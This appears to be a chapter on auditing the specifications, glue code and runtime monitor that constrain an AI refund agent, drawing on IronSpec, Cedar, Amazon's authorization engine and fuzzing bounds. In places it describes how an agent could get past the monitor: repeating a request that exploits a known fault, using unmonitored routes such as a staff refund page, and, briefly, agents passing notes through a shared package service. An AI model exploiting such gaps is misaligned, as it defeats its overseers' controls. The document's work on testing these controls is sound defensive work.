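IronSpec, a tool by Goldweber and colleagues, includes a sanity checker of about 300 lines that needs neither a program nor a proof. The checker gives a high warning if a specification ignores all of the input or leaves all of the output unconstrained. It gives a medium warning if the specification constrains only part of the output, and a low one if it depends on only part of the input. In six real verified systems, these warnings led testers to five faults. For example, the specification of an Amazon encryption library would have accepted a program that turned every message into a single zero byte, though the library's actual code appeared correct. The testers found four of the five faults through medium warnings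 and confirmed each of those in less than an hour.

A tester can also write a concrete case and have the verifier check it against the specification. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. The tester claims that the specification rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500]. The verifier instead proves that the specification accepts it, which shows that the specification allows a program to lose numbers. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such cases for five small specifications with planted faults. The cases exposed every fault, and about 70 percent of the cases needed no extra work on the proof.

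The shop could write this case: "The shop has refunded 80 dollars on an 80-dollar order, and the agent requests another 80. The rule should block the second refund." The verifier would show that the shop's first rule allows it. Someone has to think of the case, but a clerk who cannot read the formal rule could suggest it.

### Small changes that go unnoticed

IronSpec automates part of the search with mutation testing, which makes small changes and looks for those that the proof does not detect. Suppose the monitor checks that the customer owns the order and that the amount does not exceed the price, but its specification S mistakenly joins the two conditions with "or". IronSpec would proceed as follows:

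1. It makes one small change to S, such as replacing "or" with "and". Call the result S′.
2. It discards S′ if S implies S′, because any program that satisfies S would then satisfy S′ too.
3. It discards S′ if the change has made the specification vacuous.
4. It runs the full proof again with S′ and discards S′ if the proof fails.

In this example S′ survives, because the monitor does check both conditions. A reviewer then examines the behavior that S allows and S′ forbids:

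**S ∧ ¬S′.**

This includes a refund on someone else's order, so the reviewer can see that the specification is wrong.

Mutation testing revealed two faults in the six real systems. Concrete cases revealed three more, bringing IronSpec's total to ten. The systems' developers confirmed all of them. Across all the specifications tested, 61 changes survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them to be false alarms. In the verified file server daisy-nfsd, the surviving changes showed that the specification would accept a server that answered every write request with an error. Finding this took the testers one to two hours, mostly spent understanding the system. For the largest system, the automated part alone took more than three hours on a cluster of 21 servers.

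The method compares a specification with a program, so it cannot detect a requirement that both omit. Goldweber and colleagues call this case rare. It would be common for agent policies, because an engine such as Cedar or LeanGuard executes the policy itself and there is no separate program that might be stricter. The shop's monitor enforces the first refund rule exactly, so the proof would fail for any stricter version of the rule, and the method would not reveal the missing limit on repeated refunds.

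Other researchers change the program and leave the specification alone. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a program that should list the elements two arrays have in common. After its central step is deleted, the program always returns an empty list, yet the proof still succeeds. The researchers applied their tool to 794 Dafny programs and examined by hand 284 of the changes that still passed verification. These pointed to five weak specifications. Many changes pass for harmless reasons, for instance because the changed program behaves just like the original.

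Fonseca and colleagues used the same idea on IronFleet, whose server executes repeated requests only once, although its specification did not require this. Their tool disabled random pieces of code until it had switched off this feature without breaking the proof. This took an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. They already knew about the gap and told the tool which functions to change, so a search without such hints would take longer.

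Auditors can also test a specification directly with random examples. Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey, who describe this method as a lightweight alternative to proofs, reported in May 2026 on the blog Proofs and Intuitions that it detected specifications that were too weak in 10 percent of the cases in leading benchmarks for verified code generation. This suggests that people who measure how well AI writes verified code sometimes accept programs that meet a specification but not its purpose.

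### Asking whether any forbidden request gets through

Cedar's analysis can answer a question about all possible requests. The shop writes its actual rules A and a simple limit B that no rule should ever exceed. A solver then looks for a request x and a set of stored data d with

**A allows x given d, and B does not allow x given d.**

If the solver finds a refund that the shop's rules would wrongly allow, the shop gets it as a concrete example. If the solver shows that no such refund exists, the result also covers requests that an agent has chosen deliberately, which no random test can do. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying translation into logical formulas as sound (a "none exists" result is reliable), complete (every example is genuine) and decidable (the question can always be answered).

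The shop still has to get B right. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the analysis would also fail to detect three refunds of 80 dollars. In 2024 the developers were still writing the formal model of the translation, so users had to trust that the translation was correct.

### Comparing proved models with running code

By 2024 the proved model of Cedar's engine was written in Lean, and the Rust code that customers run was about nine times as long as the model. The developers look for differences between the two with differential testing, feeding both the same random policies, data and requests and comparing the answers. They also test properties of the Rust code alone. For example, printing a policy as text and reading it back should produce the same policy. Each of these tests runs for six hours a day.

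While writing the proofs, the developers found four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. Random testing exposed 21 more bugs. Eight were in the code that reads and formats policies, seven showed up in tests of the validator, and six were differences between the Rust engine and the model. In one of the six, the Rust code accepted internet addresses with numbers in base eight and the model rejected them. A difference does not show which version is wrong, and in another case the model was wrong because it rejected a valid address.

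Bugs in the validator matter because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when evaluated. For example, a rule that forbids refunds on orders flagged for fraud would have no effect if the order's data had no fraud flag field. The validator is meant to prevent such errors by rejecting the rule in advance, but this works only if the data later has the promised form. An auditor therefore needs to test both the validator and the glue code that supplies the data.

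Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three could be triggered only by inputs that the test program was very unlikely to produce, three only by malformed policies or data descriptions that it did not produce, and three were in functions that nobody had included in the tests. One of the nine was in the engine's `in` operation, which many access decisions use to determine whether a user belongs to a group. Testing found 21 other bugs, or 70 percent of the 30 known. The true share is probably lower, because the total excludes bugs that nobody has discovered.

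Random testing depends heavily on the quality of the inputs. At one point the tests executed every line of the relevant code, yet about a third of the conditions in the generated policies were simply "true" or "false". The developers wrote a better generator that reduced this share to about a tenth. Similarly, if a shop tests its gateway with random refund requests in which the customer and the order rarely match, the monitor will reject almost every request for that reason, and the tests will hardly ever reach the comparison of amounts.

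Amazon did the largest comparison of this kind when it replaced the engine that authorizes about a billion requests per second to its cloud services. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes four years of work on a formally verified replacement that had to behave exactly like the old engine. Early random tests found 13 differences between the old engine and the draft specification.

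The team then ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, without letting it make decisions. This shadow testing revealed seven more differences. One arose because the developers had dropped milliseconds from times to keep the specification simple, but some decisions depended on them. All seven were faults in the specification, not in the proofs or the tools. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. Amazon switched over in 2024 and kept the old engine running as a shadow for another month, again without finding a difference.

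This is strong evidence that the new engine reproduces the old one, including any mistakes the old one made. A shop with a new monitor usually has no trusted older monitor to compare it with. It could instead run the monitor in shadow mode while employees approve refunds, then investigate each case where they and the monitor disagree. The replay of recorded conversations that exposed overly strict rules in NOMOS is a smaller version of this test.

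Fonseca and colleagues wrote three small programs that used Verdi's glue code without the proved part. They checked whether messages and saved data came out unchanged while their fuzzer interfered with the network and the disk. These tests detected 10 of the 11 glue-code bugs in the three systems they studied. They missed the bug that made a server run out of memory when another had fallen far behind. The whole toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding the bugs by other means, so it would probably detect a smaller share in a new system.

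### Routes and conditions outside the monitor

Complete mediation requires a list of every route by which the agent can produce an effect. Part of making that list is finding out what each tool actually does. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares a tool's description with the tool's requests to the operating system, its effects in trial runs and, if necessary, its source code. A mismatch can reveal an undeclared route, for example when a file-reading tool also opens network connections.

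They tested their system on eight harmless tools and eight altered copies that behaved maliciously but kept the original descriptions. Without the source code, it judged 88 percent of the tools correctly. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.86 for blocked tools. If the right answer was to block exactly the eight malicious tools, these figures mean that it blocked six, admitted two and blocked no harmless ones. With the source code, the system found more risky behavior but also blocked more harmless tools.

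This method examines the tools an agent has, so it would not find the staff's refund page. To find such routes, the shop can start from the refund itself and ask its payment provider for every account, key and web page that can issue one. It can then try each one from inside the agent's sandbox, using test credentials and a test account. Every attempt should fail except the one through the monitored route.

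Auditors can also test a formal model of the environment. Three of the ten faults that IronSpec found were in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next entry in a blockchain even if some of them are hostile. One fault prevented a hostile computer from copying certain signatures out of some messages, although a real attacker could do so. When Goldweber and colleagues removed this restriction, the proof for the whole system failed, and they constructed a case in which the system broke its safety rule. The other two faults had the opposite effect, and one of them let a hostile computer use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The proof had passed because the faults largely canceled each other out.

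Teams that model an AI agent's environment can apply the same technique to known incidents. For example, they can test whether the modeled environment allows two agents to exchange notes through a shared package service, as OpenAI's agents did. If it does not, their proof does not cover that attack.

An operator can deliberately break other assumptions on a copy of the system. The shop could send two refund requests at the same moment, remove a record from the database, resend an old approval or stop the monitor, then check that no forbidden payment goes through.

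Some assumptions can become false after all these tests have passed, so each needs its own monitor, which must use a different source of information from the one it checks. The refund monitor's log omits payments that bypassed the monitor, but the payment provider's records include them. If the shop compares the two every night, a refund without a matching approval shows that complete mediation has failed.

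### Checks on the proof checker

A reviewer can compare Lean's list of axioms, or unproved assumptions, with the assumptions the team meant to make. There may be more of these than people expect. Amazon's new authorization engine has 2,751 lines of program code and another 1,557 lines describing how Java's standard libraries behave. The proofs assume these descriptions are accurate, so only tests can check them.

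Neither that list nor an outdated second checker exposed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An up-to-date, independently designed second checker is still worth running, because nanoda rejected several of the other false proofs that year.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the whole verification process by giving it a program that must fail, such as one that asserts an obvious falsehood, and raising an alarm if the program passes. This test exposed two of the three tool bugs they had found, including the build script that treated a crash as success. It did not expose the third, in which the verifier reported success after a user interrupted it. They advise running the test on the same machines that build the final product. Putting a false statement in each module would probably also have revealed that libcrux's build skipped some of its proofs.

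Keeping all proofs in the build can slow development. At Amazon, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, often for reasons unrelated to the change, which delayed some releases by up to 14 days. A team facing such delays may be tempted to switch off the slowest proofs. Amazon's engineers instead rewrote their least stable proofs, reducing unstable proof steps from 41 to 4. Their build system now blocks changes that would make the proofs much less stable.

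The compiler needs tests too, since it produces the code that runs. Amazon wrote its own compiler from Dafny to Java and compared it with Dafny's standard compilers on randomly generated programs. The comparison exposed several bugs, which the team fixed.

### What a clean test run proves

The calculation used for lean-zip's fuzzing also applies to a monitor. If n independent, randomly drawn requests produce no wrong decision, the 95 percent upper limit on the monitor's failure probability p is

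**1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the monitor fails on at most 1 request in 1,000. At 100,000 requests a year, that still allows up to 100 wrong decisions. To bring the limit below one wrong decision a year, the shop would need more than 300,000 clean tests.

Even if Amazon's 10¹⁵ samples were independent and typical of later traffic, the two engines could still differ on up to 3 requests in 10¹⁵. At a billion requests per second, that rate would produce about 95 differing decisions a year.

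The bound holds only if later requests have the same distribution as the tests. Let t(x) be the probability of request x in the tests and q(x) its probability in real use. If no request is more than k times as likely in real use as in the tests, so that q(x) ≤ k·t(x) for every x, then the bound becomes

**p in real use ≤ 3k/n.**

If some requests become five times as common in a busy season, the bound therefore becomes five times as large. But an agent that has found a fault can send the same request every time. Suppose the tests draw evenly from 10,000 orders and 8,000 possible amounts, which gives 80 million combinations. The agent's chosen request is then 80 million times as likely in real use as in the tests. After a million clean tests, the bound is 3 × 80,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 240. Since no probability can exceed 1, the tests give no guarantee against this agent.

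The bound can also fail when nobody is attacking. If the shop's order numbers have only reached 9,999, a million past requests will pass without error, but the glue code will start cutting order numbers short at order 10,000. The tests had zero probability of including a five-digit order number, so no value of k is large enough.

When an agent chooses its inputs, a solver or a proof gives better evidence because it covers every input in the model. The shop can hire people or use a strong AI model to search the code outside the proof for a way through. If they find none, that is some evidence that attackers of similar skill, given similar time, would also fail, but it does not give a failure rate.

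### An audit of the refund agent

The shop can record its audit in a table with one row for each assumption. Every assumption has an owner, who must repeat the tests when one of the listed events occurs.

| Assumption | Evidence before launch | Monitor in operation | Owner | Event that reopens the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule expresses what the shop wants. | Concrete cases from customer service, a vacuity check, solver queries | Nightly total of refunds for each order, compared with its original price | Head of customer service | A new kind of compensation, a new tool or a change in refund policy |
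| The monitor and the payment system receive the same order number and amount. | Random requests sent through the whole system, including very long and very large values | Comparison of each payment with the values that the monitor approved | Payments engineer | A new number format, currency or software library |
| Every refund the agent can issue passes through the monitor. | A list of all refund routes, with an attempt on each from the agent's sandbox | Alarm for any payment without an approval | Security engineer | A new password, key, tool or network connection, or a more capable model |
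| Prices and owners in the database are correct, and simultaneous requests cannot evade the limit. | Missing records, wrong prices and simultaneous requests on a test copy | Alarm when someone changes the price of a paid order | Database administrator | New write access or a move to more than one server |
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the compiler translates them correctly. | List of axioms, a second checker, a program that must fail | Build stops if any proof does not run, and someone reads security notices | Build engineer | A new version or a reported bug |

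A more capable model appears under refund routes because tests with its predecessor do not show what the new agent can reach.

The methods differ widely in how well they detect the four failures planted at the beginning: the repeated 80-dollar refund, the order number that the glue code truncates, the staff's refund page, and the wrongly certified monitor that records 735.36 dollars as 80.

| Method | Repeated refunds | Shortened order number | Staff refund page | 735.36 dollars recorded as 80 |
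|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity check | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Concrete cases for the rule | Catches, if someone writes a case with an earlier refund | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Mutation of the rule | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Solver query about single requests | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Random tests of the whole system against a second version of the rule | Misses, if both versions lack the limit | Catches, if the tests include five-digit orders | Misses | Catches, if the tests include amounts above 655.35 dollars |
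| Attempts on every refund route | Misses | Misses | Catches, if the list includes the page | Misses |
| Second proof checker | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches, unless it has the same flaw |
| Nightly comparison with the payment provider's records | Catches, if it adds up refunds for each order | Catches | Catches | Catches |

Vacuity checks, mutation and solver queries fail on all four, although they have found real faults elsewhere. The shop's rule restricts real calls, so it is not vacuous. It also correctly limits each individual refund, so solver queries find no fault.

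For the random tests, the range of amounts matters more than the number of tests. Suppose each test uses an 80-dollar order and an amount drawn evenly from 1 cent to 1,000 dollars. The monitor wrongly approves any amount from 655.36 to 735.36 dollars, which is about 8 percent of the range, so 36 tests have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. If the amounts stop at 500 dollars, no number of tests will expose it.

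The nightly comparison catches all four, but only after the shop has paid. The shop can prevent some of the loss by holding refunds above 200 dollars until the comparison has finished. This would stop the 300-dollar refund from the staff page and the 735.36-dollar refund, and most customers with small orders would notice no delay. The hold has to be in the payment system, because one in the agent's gateway would not apply to refunds from the staff page.
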